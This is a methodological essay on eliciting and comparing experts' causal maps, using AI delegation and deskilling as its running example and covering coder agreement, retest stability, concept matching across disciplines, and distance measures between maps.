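When an AI system interviews a real expert, the answers come from a person. The system could read the expert's papers beforehand, draft a causal map and ask about the gaps. For example, if the expert has written that delegation reduces skill, the system could ask whether loss of skill also affects delegation. The expert could also correct wrong signs and reject inferred premises during the interview.

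An interviewer who knows a lot can end up supplying the beliefs they are supposed to record, as Morgan's team found when they sent engineering students to ask their friends about radon. A language model acting as the interviewer poses the same danger, because it can suggest a plausible mechanism for almost anything. The system should therefore let experts give their own account before it mentions any concept they haven't raised, and mark every link that first appeared in one of its questions. Researchers could then randomly assign experts to a human or an AI interviewer with the same opening questions, and compare how many links in each group's maps came from the experts themselves.

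## Tests of whether elicited maps are stable and true

Interviewers can distort a causal map by suggesting links to the expert, but maps can also be unreliable for other reasons. Another coder might read the same transcript differently, the expert might draw a different map next week, or a different procedure might produce a different map. These problems are separate, so two coders can agree perfectly on how to code a transcript even if the expert would draw a different map the next day. A map can be stable in all three ways and still misrepresent how the expert reasons or how the world works.

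### Two coders, one text

Some of the best figures on coder agreement come from *Narratives about the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a study in which thousands of Americans and 111 academic economists explained in their own words why prices were rising so fast in 2021 and 2022. Two research assistants independently turned each answer into a small causal map, choosing from a fixed list of factors such as labor shortages and government spending. If one assistant included a factor, the other did too 88% of the time. For causal links between factors, the figure was 77%.

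Agreement on whole maps was much lower. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), the two assistants drew exactly the same map for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's map contained an indirect effect, such as the pandemic raising prices by disrupting supply chains, the other's map was identical only 21% of the time.

Coders who usually agree on single links can still often disagree about a whole map. The households' maps had 2.8 links on average. If coders matched on each link independently 77% of the time, they would match on all of them about 48% of the time, which is close to the actual figure. The chance would be 27% for five links, as on A's map, and under 1% for 20. The assistants also had an easier job than someone coding an hour-long interview about AI, because the answers were short and the factors were fixed in advance.

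Coders of spoken interviews did a little worse. Van den Broek, Luomba and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, interviewed 30 Tanzanian fishers about changes in the number of Nile perch in Lake Victoria. Two coders practiced together on ten interviews and then agreed on 72.7% of their codes for the other 20. One coder worked only from an English translation.

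Percentages like these can mislead, because coders who guessed would agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)* defines as

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

where Pr(a) is the share of decisions on which the coders agree and Pr(e) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 or less if the coders do no better than chance.

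Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for causal maps because most possible links are absent. Suppose two coders map a text with 20 concepts, which allows 380 possible links. Each coder records 30 links, and 15 of these are the same. They agree on those 15 and on the 335 links that neither recorded. That is 92% agreement, even though half of each coder's links are missing from the other's map. Two coders who each chose 30 links at random would agree on about 85% of decisions, so kappa is only 0.46. Andre and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only links that at least one assistant had recorded. Coders choosing at random would seldom agree on those links.

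When kappa is poor, researchers can have everything coded twice and discuss the differences. Spooren and Degand suggest this in *Coding coherence relations* for relations between parts of a text, where their own sample had a poor kappa. They also consider using a single coder, at the risk of bias, or reporting more detailed agreement statistics. Andre and colleagues used double coding and had someone settle each conflict. Their coders agreed more on coarser questions, such as whether an answer mentioned anything to do with demand (94%). Coders of AI interviews would probably find it easier to agree that an expert thinks AI erodes skill than to agree on the exact causal links.

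### The same person twice

Andre and colleagues asked 384 people their question about inflation twice, three days apart. The correlation between the factors people mentioned the first time and the second was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical answers. For comparison, they cite figures of 0.71 to 0.86 for economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks.

Links may be less stable than factors. Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin (2021), in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks*, recruited 231 people in Sweden who had screened positive for depression. Each chose between 7 and 15 problems from a list, such as poor sleep or worrying, then said which of the other problems caused each one and by how much. When they rated the links again in the same session, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.81 for their answers about which problems had the most influence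 overall. Klintwall and colleagues think people tended to pick the same main cause both times but differed on what else it caused.

Both groups were lay people, and retest figures for experts' maps of AI are hard to find. Someone who has argued about delegation for ten years may well give steadier answers than someone asked about inflation for the first time. Researchers need to check this, because a difference between expert A's map and expert B's means little if A's own map would change as much within a week. They could ask some of the experts to draw a second map two weeks later without seeing the first, then show them both maps and ask about each change, since an expert who has read a new study in the meantime may have changed a link for good reason.

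### Drawing freely or answering every pair

*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared two ways of eliciting a causal map. In freehand mapping, participants drew the links they thought of. In pairwise mapping, they judged the possible relationships between concepts one pair at a time. The pairwise maps were more elaborate, but participants found the task harder and less engaging, and thought it represented their views less well.

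The number of questions grows quickly with the number of concepts. Each of n concepts might affect any of the n − 1 others, so a complete set has n(n − 1) questions. The five concepts on the maps of A and B require 20 questions, and twenty concepts would require 380. At 15 seconds each, 380 questions would take over an hour and a half.

When an expert is asked about every possible link between concepts, most of the answers should be "no". In *Cognitive Maps of Complex Systems Show Hierarchical Structure and Scale-Free Properties*, the pooled maps of stakeholders in various systems contained about 5% of the possible links. With twenty concepts, that would be about 18 links. If a tired expert also said "yes" by mistake to 5% of the other 362 questions, the map would gain another 18, and half of its links would be false. Ambuehl and colleagues warn that asking about every relation may also point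 out causal paths that people would otherwise have ignored.

People who draw maps freehand make the opposite mistake and leave out links they believe in but didn't think of at the time. Ambuehl and colleagues mention two studies in which answers to a full list of questions came closer to the true causal system than drawings did, although one of the studies relied on very strong assumptions. So the prompted links may be right even if nobody would have volunteered them. Causal Map cites the participants' reactions in the 2004 study as a reason to use lighter methods when the aim is to capture how people think. That seems fair, but participants' feeling that a map doesn't represent their thinking is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because people may not recognize a belief they have never put into words.

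In the Tanzanian study, fishers described causes and the links between them in an interview, then a few minutes later built a map on a tablet by choosing from 15 pictures of possible causes, such as illegal fishing gear, and joining them with arrows. The interviews produced an average of 3.7 causes per fisher, and the tablet produced 8.9. The tablet maps included 78% of the causes from the interviews but only 55% of the links.

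Even the 78% is less impressive than it looks, because a fisher who picked 8.9 of the 15 pictures at random would include about 59% of the causes he had mentioned. The larger maps also don't prove that the tablet draws out more of what people believe, because the fishers spent longer on it, always used it second, and may have felt obliged to use many of the pictures. Van den Broek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people supplied their own concepts under both methods and the maps were equally complex, which suggests that the ready-made list accounts for much of the difference.

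Smaller details of a procedure can influence the result too. *Belief Miner* (2024), which describes an online system for collecting causal beliefs about climate change, suggests that the order in which variables were shown may have affected which ones people chose. *Ecosystems in the Mind*, a study of a Turkish wetland, warns that the size of a map depends on the length of the interview and the interviewer's skill, so one expert's map may be bigger than another's only because of how the interviews were conducted.

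A sensible compromise for a study of AI experts is to let them draw their maps first, then ask about a limited number of missing links, such as those on other experts' maps, and mark any links they add in response.

### Whether people reason with the maps they draw

Ambuehl and Huang (2025) let people interact for 100 rounds with a system of three variables, each of which could be on or off. Participants then stated what they believed would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value, and drew the causal relations as a diagram. Their stated beliefs predicted their choices well, but their diagrams predicted neither their choices nor their stated beliefs. This result should worry anyone who collects causal maps.

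Part of the problem may be that people read diagrams differently from researchers. Researchers take a missing arrow in such a diagram to rule out a direct effect, and an arrow to mean only that one is possible. Someone drawing from memory may leave out an arrow because the effect seems minor. The result may not apply to experts, who draw subjects they know well, because the participants had only just learned about an artificial system. Still, it means that researchers shouldn't assume a drawing shows what someone believes.

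People's causal explanations seem to matter for their forecasts. In the inflation study, people who blamed the energy crisis expected higher inflation over the next year, while those who blamed pent-up demand from the pandemic expected lower inflation. These differences could have had other causes, so Andre and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave some people an explanation of inflation based on government spending and others one based on energy, then showed them forecasts of future government spending. Only those given the spending explanation expected more inflation when the spending forecast was higher.

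Researchers could run a similar check on AI experts without misleading anyone. After A has drawn his map, they could ask him whether hospitals that train doctors to check AI will delegate more to it or less. His map implies they will delegate less, so if he says more, he has either left something off the map or drawn an arrow he doesn't use.

### Loops, bathtubs and zippers

A map can accurately represent an expert's thinking and still contain mistakes that many people make. *The Structure, the Dynamics and the Survivability of Social Systems* cites a passage by John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stating that people generally ignore feedback and fail to appreciate delays. Feedback and delays both matter for gradual change, but the evidence that experts overlook them is uneven.

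Axelrod found almost no loops in the maps of political leaders, who were experienced decision makers. Andre and colleagues also found almost no loops in lay people's explanations of inflation. But they had asked what caused a particular rise in prices, which invites people to tell a story that ends with prices. Their list of factors included expected inflation, which leads workers to bargain for higher wages and firms to raise prices. That is most of a loop, but the coders would have recorded it as an arrow into inflation.

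People do report loops if the questions allow for them. One woman in the depression study said that ruminating made her feel alone and sad, and that feeling alone and sad made her ruminate. An interviewer who hears only a chain should therefore ask whether its last step affects its first.

The evidence that people misjudge accumulation is harder to dismiss. In *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman showed students at MIT's business school graphs of water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in it. Many drew a line that rose and fell with the inflow, though the level rises whenever more water enters than leaves. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) found that most of the MIT graduate students they tested thought carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could stop rising while emissions still exceeded removals. Many of these students had studied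 technical subjects, but they weren't climate scientists, so the experiments don't show that specialists make this mistake in their own field.

Human skill builds up and is lost in a similar way. Suppose a hospital system has 100 doctors who can read scans without AI. Each year it loses 15 of them to retirement or lack of practice and trains 5 new ones. If it doubles its training, the number still falls, by 5 a year instead of 10. A causal map with a plus from training to skill could easily give the impression that skill will recover. Researchers who suspect this misunderstanding could ask experts to sketch how training and skill change over time.

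People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked students at Yale to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how each one works. After trying, the students gave themselves lower ratings. The drop was much smaller for knowledge of facts or procedures, so they were not overconfident about everything.

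People with specialist training make this error too. In *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major, apparently because they didn't realize how much they had forgotten. A college major involves far less training than a research career, but the finding suggests that experts could write out the steps behind a link before rating its strength. If they had already rated it, the researcher could keep the earlier rating to see how much it changes.

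### Few outcomes to score

An expert on AI and public influence may wait decades to find out whether they were right, while weather forecasters find out the next day. Nobody can run the same thirty years again without AI, and governments may act on a warning and prevent what it predicted.

Experts can disagree about a mechanism even when they have plentiful data. Economists have far more past cases to learn from than experts on AI do. Yet when Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, asked 1,500 experts how various economic shocks would affect unemployment and inflation, the answers varied widely, even on whether an effect would be positive or negative. The experts had all received the same information about the shocks, but some seem to have been thinking of different channels. Experts who give opposite signs for the same effect under the same conditions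 can't all be right.

Researchers can at least test experts on a similar system that has already been studied. Airline cockpits are a good candidate, because pilots have relied on automation for decades. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An expert who predicts this pattern without having seen the study has shown some understanding of how delegating tasks to automation affects skill, though she could still be wrong about voters or governments.

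### Deskilling as a test of one link

Researchers can already test the link from delegation to practiced skill. A and B both give it a minus sign, and studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support that sign.

The evidence closest to their claim comes from four Polish centers that introduced AI for finding growths during colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so this looks like a loss of existing skill. But the study was not an experiment, the patients differed between the two periods, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so some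 other change at the time may explain the drop.

Randomized experiments give firmer evidence, but on a slightly different question. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. These students solved more practice problems than students without access, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without one.

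Both experiments concern people who failed to learn something, not people who lost a skill. "Practiced skill" on the maps of A and B covers both problems, and the researcher might do better to split it. Regular practice could preserve the skills of a hospital's current doctors, but in twenty years their successors might still never have learned to read a scan.

The programming study is also relevant to the next link, from skill to the ability to check AI. The gap between the two groups was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a large part of checking an AI programmer's work. But the study covered one short session, and people who work with a library for years may catch up.

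None of these studies measured whether organizations change how much they delegate when their staff get worse at checking, which is the link that A and B dispute. They also don't show that the shared links are strong enough to affect public influence over decades.

Researchers could use the next deskilling study to test the experts as well as the link from delegation to skill. Before the results come out, each expert would predict how much performance without AI will change and say which steps lead to that change. An expert who gave the link a weight of −0.7 should predict a larger fall than one who gave it −0.2. If she doesn't, the researcher should ask what she meant by the weight before using it in any calculation.

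## Matching concepts across disciplines

The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have become worse at finding growths without AI, but they still carried out whole examinations themselves. A researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would call that decline deskilling. A labor sociologist might disagree, because nobody had broken up the doctors' job into simpler ones. If both experts drew an arrow from AI to "deskilling", their maps would look the same even though they meant different things by the word. Researchers therefore have to match the concepts on two maps before they compare the links.

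### Two meanings of deskilling

Labor sociologists associate deskilling with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). According to *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), Braverman argued that managers keep planning for themselves and have workers carry out fragments of the work, which require less training and lower wages. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* describes knowledge of the work passing from workers to management. Deskilling in this sense happens to a job. A cabinetmaker who moves to an assembly line has a deskilled job from his first day there, although he can still build a cabinet.

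In human factors, deskilling means that a person loses skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators are expected to take over when an automatic system fails, but that physical skills deteriorate without use. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) calls such a loss "skill decay", and *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls it "de-skilling".

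The choice of meaning can reverse the sign of a link, so a sociologist and an engineer could give the same link opposite signs and both be right. Deskilling in Braverman's sense lowers the cost of training, because simple jobs are quick to learn. Deskilling in the human factors sense raises that cost, because employers have to pay for practice that the work no longer provides. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

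Some papers mix the two meanings. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that participants' confidence in solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0% to 72.7% over three waves of questions, and presents this as support for Braverman's concerns. But lower confidence doesn't show that anyone reorganized the participants' work. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses "deskilling" both for what happened when earlier technologies eliminated jobs and for a process sustained by workers' overreliance on technology.

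Even within medicine, the word covers several things. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) describes doctors who lose a skill, doctors who never learn it, and a profession in which nobody remembers the skill, so nobody can teach it.

A broad concept such as "skill" can also hide opposite effects. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026) argues that deskilling and upskilling happen together, as AI makes tasks easier to carry out and judgment more valuable. If an expert thinks AI weakens one skill by 0.5 and strengthens another by 0.5, a coder who averages the two will record no effect.

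### Power and agency

In political science, a classic definition comes from Robert Dahl (1957), who wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Economists often mean market power, which Abba Lerner (1934) measured as

(P − C) / P

where P is the price of a product and C is the cost of making one more unit. A company that charges $10 for something that costs it $8 scores 0.2. In AI safety, Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) as, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many different goals.

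Suppose an economist says that competition between AI companies reduces their power. This is usually true of market power, because competition pushes prices down toward costs, but it may be false of power in Dahl's sense. A single wheat farmer has almost no market power, yet farmers as a group have won subsidies from many governments. AI companies with thin profits could likewise have a lot of political influence if governments couldn't function without their products. If competition also leads companies to give their AI systems more money and tools, the systems' power in Turner's sense increases.

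"Agency" is at least as hard to match across disciplines. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one person has another act on their behalf and delegates some decisions to them. For an economist who uses the word this way, delegation creates agency by definition. Predd and colleagues, who want people to keep meaningful agency as AI advances, have reason to worry that delegation will reduce it. Other AI researchers use "agency" to mean an AI system's ability to pursue goals without detailed instructions. People might delegate more to a system with more of this ability, so the causal arrow would run from agency to delegation.

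### Ways to match concepts

The easiest way to get comparable maps is to give every expert the same list of concepts. Causal Map lists several publications by the management researcher Mauri Laukkanen and colleagues that use standardized pools of concepts. A shared list reduces the work of coding, but it leaves out ideas its author didn't think of, such as the loan officer's remark that customers trust her less. A sociologist and an engineer can also both pick "deskilling" and mean different things by it. The list should therefore define each concept and let experts add concepts of their own.

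If experts name their concepts freely, a researcher has to match them afterward. *Tools and analytic techniques to synthesise community knowledge in CBPR* gives an example in which one person names "proximity to fast food" as a driver of unhealthy eating, another names "distance to junk food restaurant", and the research team treats these as one concept. But proximity falls as distance rises, so a coder who merges them has to reverse the signs on one person's links, or two people who agree will seem to disagree.

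Matching concepts by hand is slow. *Constructing causal loop diagrams from large interview data sets* (Newberry and Carhart, 2023) compared four ways of building maps from a project with 123 interviews. Partial automation saved some time, but researchers had to take care with concepts at the edges of each theme.

In a workshop, participants can agree on the wording themselves. Broekhuizen, Ifeanyichi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy options for surgical mentoring*, held four one-day workshops in Zambia on how specialist surgeons could train staff at district hospitals. Participants added a concept to the map only if the group agreed to include it and agreed on its wording. This takes a day of everyone's time, and the agreement covers only that workshop's participants, so two reviewers still had to match concepts between the four maps.

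The reviewers' agreement on what counted as a match ranged from 54% to 95% across pairs of maps. It was lowest when they compared a central hospital's map with those of two district hospitals. The 95% came from a pair in which one workshop had started from a diagram based on the earlier workshops. Experts on AI from different disciplines will probably share less vocabulary than hospital staff in one country, so researchers should expect many doubtful matches.

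Text embeddings can speed up the search for matches. A language model turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares two lists u and v by the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. *Integration of large-scale community-developed causal loop diagrams* (Valdivia Cabrera, Johnstone and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 13 maps of children's health and wellbeing from communities in Victoria, Australia. The maps had 592 different concepts, which made 161,182 pairs across maps. An expert judged the 1,123 pairs that scored above 0.7. The best model, which merged pairs above 0.75, had an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a method that only counts shared words. It merged 344 concepts into 66 groups and left the other 248 unchanged, reducing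 the total to 314.

The F1 score probably overstates the models' performance, because the expert never saw matches that every model had scored low. Only one person decided which merges were right, and Valdivia Cabrera and colleagues recommend that several people do this in future.

Some of the errors would seriously damage a causal map. The model gave a high score to the pair "availability of healthy food" and "consumption of healthy food", but the first causes the second, so merging them would delete a link. Merging "practiced skill" with "ability to check AI" would also delete a link, one that A and B both draw. The model also missed matches, such as "culturally appropriate environments" and "language and cultural barriers", which it scored below the threshold although the expert considered them the same idea framed in opposite ways.

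Matches can also form chains. If a researcher matches X with Y and Y with Z, the software may group all three even if X and Z are quite different. In the Australian maps, "housing affordability" and "affordability of health food" ended up in one group because both matched the general concept "affordability". Broekhuizen and colleagues used a similar rule, and their largest group had 11 concepts, including "staff capacity and skills", "trained operating theatre staff" and "human resources". Anyone who used this merged concept to study deskilling could not tell a hospital whose staff had lost skills from one whose staff had left.

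A hierarchy avoids this by keeping the specific concepts and placing them under a general one. "Loss of skill" could have "skill lost through disuse", "skill never learned" and "planning moved to managers" beneath it. The researcher would draw a link to the general concept only if it holds for all three. The drawback is that experts have to answer more questions, and someone has to design the levels, because software may not find sensible ones. When researchers used cluster analysis on the wetland maps in *Ecosystems in the Mind*, they got one big cluster and several small ones.

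By contrast, *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) instructs a language model to strip adjectives and other modifiers from concepts before combining synonyms. This may be harmless in the single essay the paper analyzes, but it would turn "political power" and "economic power" into the same concept.

### Four phrases merged in three ways

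In a hypothetical study, a sociologist says that "simplified jobs" lead to more "work given to AI", which leads to more missed errors. A human factors researcher says that more "tasks done by AI" lead to "rusty skills" and to more missed errors. Both experts use the term "missed errors", so only the other four terms need matching. All four causal links are positive.

| Merge | Concepts left | Feedback loop | Link that both experts assert |
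|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | AI use, deskilling, missed errors | AI use → deskilling → AI use | AI use → missed errors |
| Fine | All five phrases | None | None |
| By meaning | Simplified jobs, delegation, rusty skills, missed errors | None | Delegation → missed errors |

In the coarse merge, the coder files "simplified jobs" and "rusty skills" under deskilling. The sociologist's arrow from deskilling to AI use then combines with the other researcher's arrow from AI use to deskilling to form a reinforcing loop that neither expert described. If each link has a weight of 0.6, 36% of any change in AI use feeds back into AI use after one trip around the loop. Without a squashing function, a rise of 1 in AI use would grow to 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, and the extra 0.56 would come from the coder's decision to merge the two concepts.

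The fine merge adds no false loop, but it keeps "work given to AI" and "tasks done by AI" as separate concepts. The two experts therefore seem to agree on nothing, even though both think delegation leads to missed errors.

The loop could still be real if employers simplify jobs when their staff's skills become rusty, which would make it easier to give more work to AI. The researcher should ask the experts whether they believe in this link from rusty skills to simplified jobs.

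Broekhuizen and colleagues faced a similar question. On their merged map, "benefits to patients" was one of the ten main barriers to surgical mentoring. They traced this to a chain in which better surgery leaves fewer patients waiting, so the hospital gives surgery lower priority and then takes less part in the meetings that keep mentoring going. This might well happen, but the shortest such path had six links, and participants had checked their own workshop's map but not the merged one, so nobody knows whether any of them believed the whole chain.

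### Shared vocabularies for AI

Projects that harmonize AI terms differ in how much of the original wording they keep. The European Union and the United States published shared definitions of 65 AI terms in 2023. The same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *The Language of Trustworthy AI*, a glossary that often lists several definitions of a term with their sources. A single definition helps officials write compatible rules, but the glossary is a better model for studying how experts disagree.

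MIT FutureTech, which later ran the survey of 272 experts, had a much larger matching problem in its *AI Risk Repository* (2024). The researchers sorted 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications into 23 categories and kept quotations from the original documents. One category combines power centralization with the unfair distribution of benefits. These often occur together, but a small group could hold nearly all the power and still share the money generously. A map with one concept for both couldn't show this case, in which citizens would be in the dependent position that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

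Smaller groups can define terms as they go, as the two camps on AI's future did with "strong AGI" in their joint essay.

### When a translation removes the disagreement

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival theories can give the same word different meanings. In Newton's physics, for example, mass is conserved, while in Einstein's it can be converted into energy. "Deskilling" may be such a word. Braverman's version includes a cause, which is that employers take control of how work is done in order to turn the time they buy from workers into actual work. A coder who translates this as "fall in skill" leaves out the employers and their motive. The sociologist then seems to accept the human factors researcher's remedy of regular practice without AI, although she may think it useless as long as managers do all the planning.

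Giordano, Pluchinotta and colleagues also object to treating ambiguity only as an obstacle. They use fuzzy cognitive maps to show differences in how participants understand a problem, and try to make those differences useful to the group.

The objection is a good reason not to force a match, but researchers can still compare the theories by measuring what each one is about. At a hospital that adopts AI, they could test how well doctors work without it and record which decisions doctors are still allowed to make themselves. The colonoscopy study addresses only the first, and its evidence is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the study covered only 19 doctors and that other measures, such as the number of adenomas found per examination, did not fall significantly.

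### Recording both versions

Olazabal, Neumann and colleagues (2018) warn in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Participatory Systems Modelling* that interviewees may understand a mapping exercise differently and that analysts bring their own biases to the data. They recommend processing and combining maps in a way that others can trace. A traceable record for the four phrases above could look like this.

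| Expert | Expert's words | Specific concept | General concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociologist | "Simplified jobs" | Work split into simple tasks | Deskilling |
| Sociologist | "Work given to AI" | Delegation to AI | AI use |
| Human factors researcher | "Tasks done by AI" | Delegation to AI | AI use |
| Human factors researcher | "Rusty skills" | Skill lost through disuse | Deskilling |

The researcher should always keep the expert's original words, and should note who made each match and whether the match reversed any signs. The researcher should then run every comparison twice, once with the specific concepts and once with the general ones. If a loop or an agreement appears only with the general concepts, the researcher should report it as a product of the merge until the experts have seen and accepted the merged wording.

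## Measuring how far two experts' maps differ

After matching the concepts on two maps, a researcher can use a formula to express how far the maps differ as a single number. But different formulas count different things. By one common formula, A's and B's maps are only 5% of the way from identical to completely opposed, even though the loop on A's map amplifies delegation and the loop on B's map counters it.

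### Overlap

The simplest measure is overlap, the number of items on both maps divided by the number of distinct items across the two. A and B use the same five concepts, so their concept overlap is 5/5, or 1. Their link overlap is also 5/5 if the researcher ignores signs. If signs count, A and B share four links, and their two versions of the disputed link are counted separately. That makes six distinct links and an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

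Overlap falls when one map is bigger than the other. If one expert draws 10 links and another draws the same 10 plus 20 more, their overlap is only 0.33, although they may not disagree about anything. The second expert may just have had a longer interview. The researcher can also report the share of the smaller map's links that appear on the larger one, which here is 100%.

To interpret the overlap between two experts' maps, it also helps to know how much two maps of the same text overlap. When Gemini and GPT-4.1 mapped the same essay by Kissinger and his colleagues, their maps shared at most 11 of 24 concepts, an overlap of 0.46. So if a model extracts two experts' maps and they overlap by 0.46, they may differ no more than two maps of the same text would.

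### Distance ratios and missing concepts

Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed formulas for comparing two people's maps, or one person's maps at different times. Markóczy and Goldberg, in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps* (1995), refined the approach. The result is the distance ratio, which adds up the differences between two link matrices and divides by the largest total possible. For two maps with the same n concepts and only signs on the links, it is

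distance = Σ|aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ| / 2n(n − 1)

where aᵢⱼ is 1, −1 or 0 for a positive link, a negative link or no link from concept i to concept j on A's map, and bᵢⱼ is the same for B's. A link that only one expert draws adds 1 to the total, and a link with opposite signs adds 2. For A and B, the distance is 2 / (2 × 5 × 4), or 0.05. If they had 20 concepts and still disagreed about one sign, it would be 0.003. The formula counts every link that both experts left out as agreement, so large maps with few links look very similar.

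Suppose B now adds the loan officer's concept, customer trust, and draws a negative link to it from delegation, while A has never mentioned the concept. Markóczy and Goldberg require the researcher to state how to interpret such missing information. The three options are to leave the concept out, to count the link B drew as one difference, or to count every link the concept could have had with the other five concepts as a difference, on the grounds that A has no view on any of them.

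| Measure | A and B | After B adds customer trust |
|---|---|---|
| Concept overlap | 1 | 0.83 |
| Link overlap, ignoring signs | 1 | 0.83 |
| Link overlap, with signs | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Distance, leaving the concept out | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distance, counting the link B drew | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Distance, counting every possible link | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The choice matters even more when the maps share fewer concepts. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, compared two textbook diagrams of a growing company, which had 8 and 13 concepts and shared six. They report a distance of 11%, counting only links that someone drew. Leaving out the unshared concepts would give 7%, and counting every possible link would give 74%. A researcher should probably leave out unshared concepts and report the concept overlap separately, so that readers can distinguish disagreements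 between experts from concepts that only one expert included.

*Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* gives partial credit for a causal link with the wrong sign. That makes sense for judging how well someone has turned a text into a map, but not for comparing two experts' maps, because the sign may be all the experts disagree about.

### Correlation and a permutation test

A researcher can also correlate the cells of the two matrices, leaving out the diagonal because no concept on these maps affects itself directly. For A and B, the correlation across the remaining 20 cells is 0.60 using only the signs and 0.76 using the link strengths from earlier. If B adds customer trust and the researcher fills A's missing cells with zeros, the correlation between the signs drops to 0.54, although A has said nothing new.

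The cells aren't independent, because someone who considers delegation important will probably draw several links to and from it. A permutation test avoids the assumption of independence that an ordinary significance test would make. The researcher shuffles the concept names on one map, moving each concept's row and column together so that the map keeps its shape, and recalculates the correlation. Five concepts can be arranged in 120 ways. For A and B, only the original arrangement gives a correlation as high as 0.60, so the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. Larger maps have too many arrangements to try them all, so the researcher samples a few thousand.

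Passing this test shows only that the maps match better than they would if the names were assigned at random. Two people who know that practice maintains skill and that competition encourages delegation would easily pass. A researcher can use the test to check whether A and B are talking about the same system, but not whether they expect the same things from it.

### Loops and levels of detail

Schaffernicht and Groesser's two diagrams share only three of their 25 different links, yet both contain the same four feedback loops. In one diagram, for example, more demand hurts the company's performance, customers notice, and demand falls. The other diagram has the same loop, but it runs through the order backlog and the delivery delay. A's and B's maps differ in nearly the opposite way, since they have the same links with only one sign changed, but their loops are of opposite types.

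Researchers can compare loops by listing those on each map and checking which match in both meaning and type. Deciding what counts as a match takes judgment. The company diagrams share all four loops if matching loops only need to describe the same process, but none if they must contain exactly the same concepts.

Differences in detail also distort comparisons of links. Suppose A replaces the link from delegation to practiced skill with two links, one from delegation to hours of practice (−) and one from hours of practice to practiced skill (+). A still agrees with B about how delegation affects skill, but their signed link overlap falls from 4/6 (0.67) to 3/8 (0.38). *Absent or distant?* therefore proposes comparing chains of links as well as single links.

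*Making Mental Models of Dynamic Systems Comparable* goes further by removing the extra detail before the comparison. The researcher selects concepts at a similar level of detail and replaces each path between them with one link. Multiplying the signs along A's path gives (−)(+) = −, which matches the sign of B's direct link, so the overlap returns to 0.67. A later article, *Mental models of dynamic systems are different*, illustrates the procedure with nine participants and keeps information about delays. However, the procedure removes "hours of practice", which may be where A thinks a hospital should intervene, so the researcher should keep the original map too.

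A study of AI should compare delays separately, because an arrow looks the same whether a change takes two years or thirty. *Automating the comparison of mental models of dynamical systems* describes software for a method that accounts for delays and calculates separate distances for elements, loops and whole maps.

### Comparing consequences

A researcher can find out whether two experts expect the same consequences by running both maps under the same conditions, using the rule for fuzzy cognitive maps. In the earlier run with staff training, every concept's final value differed by no more than about 0.01 between the two maps.

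A researcher who compared only the values after training would conclude that the experts agree. The values match because training returns the ability to check AI to about its usual level, where the disputed link has almost no effect. The experts' disagreement shows in the effect of training, which lowers delegation on A's map and raises it on B's. Researchers should therefore compare the effects of several interventions as well as the final values, and include interventions that act on the disputed links.

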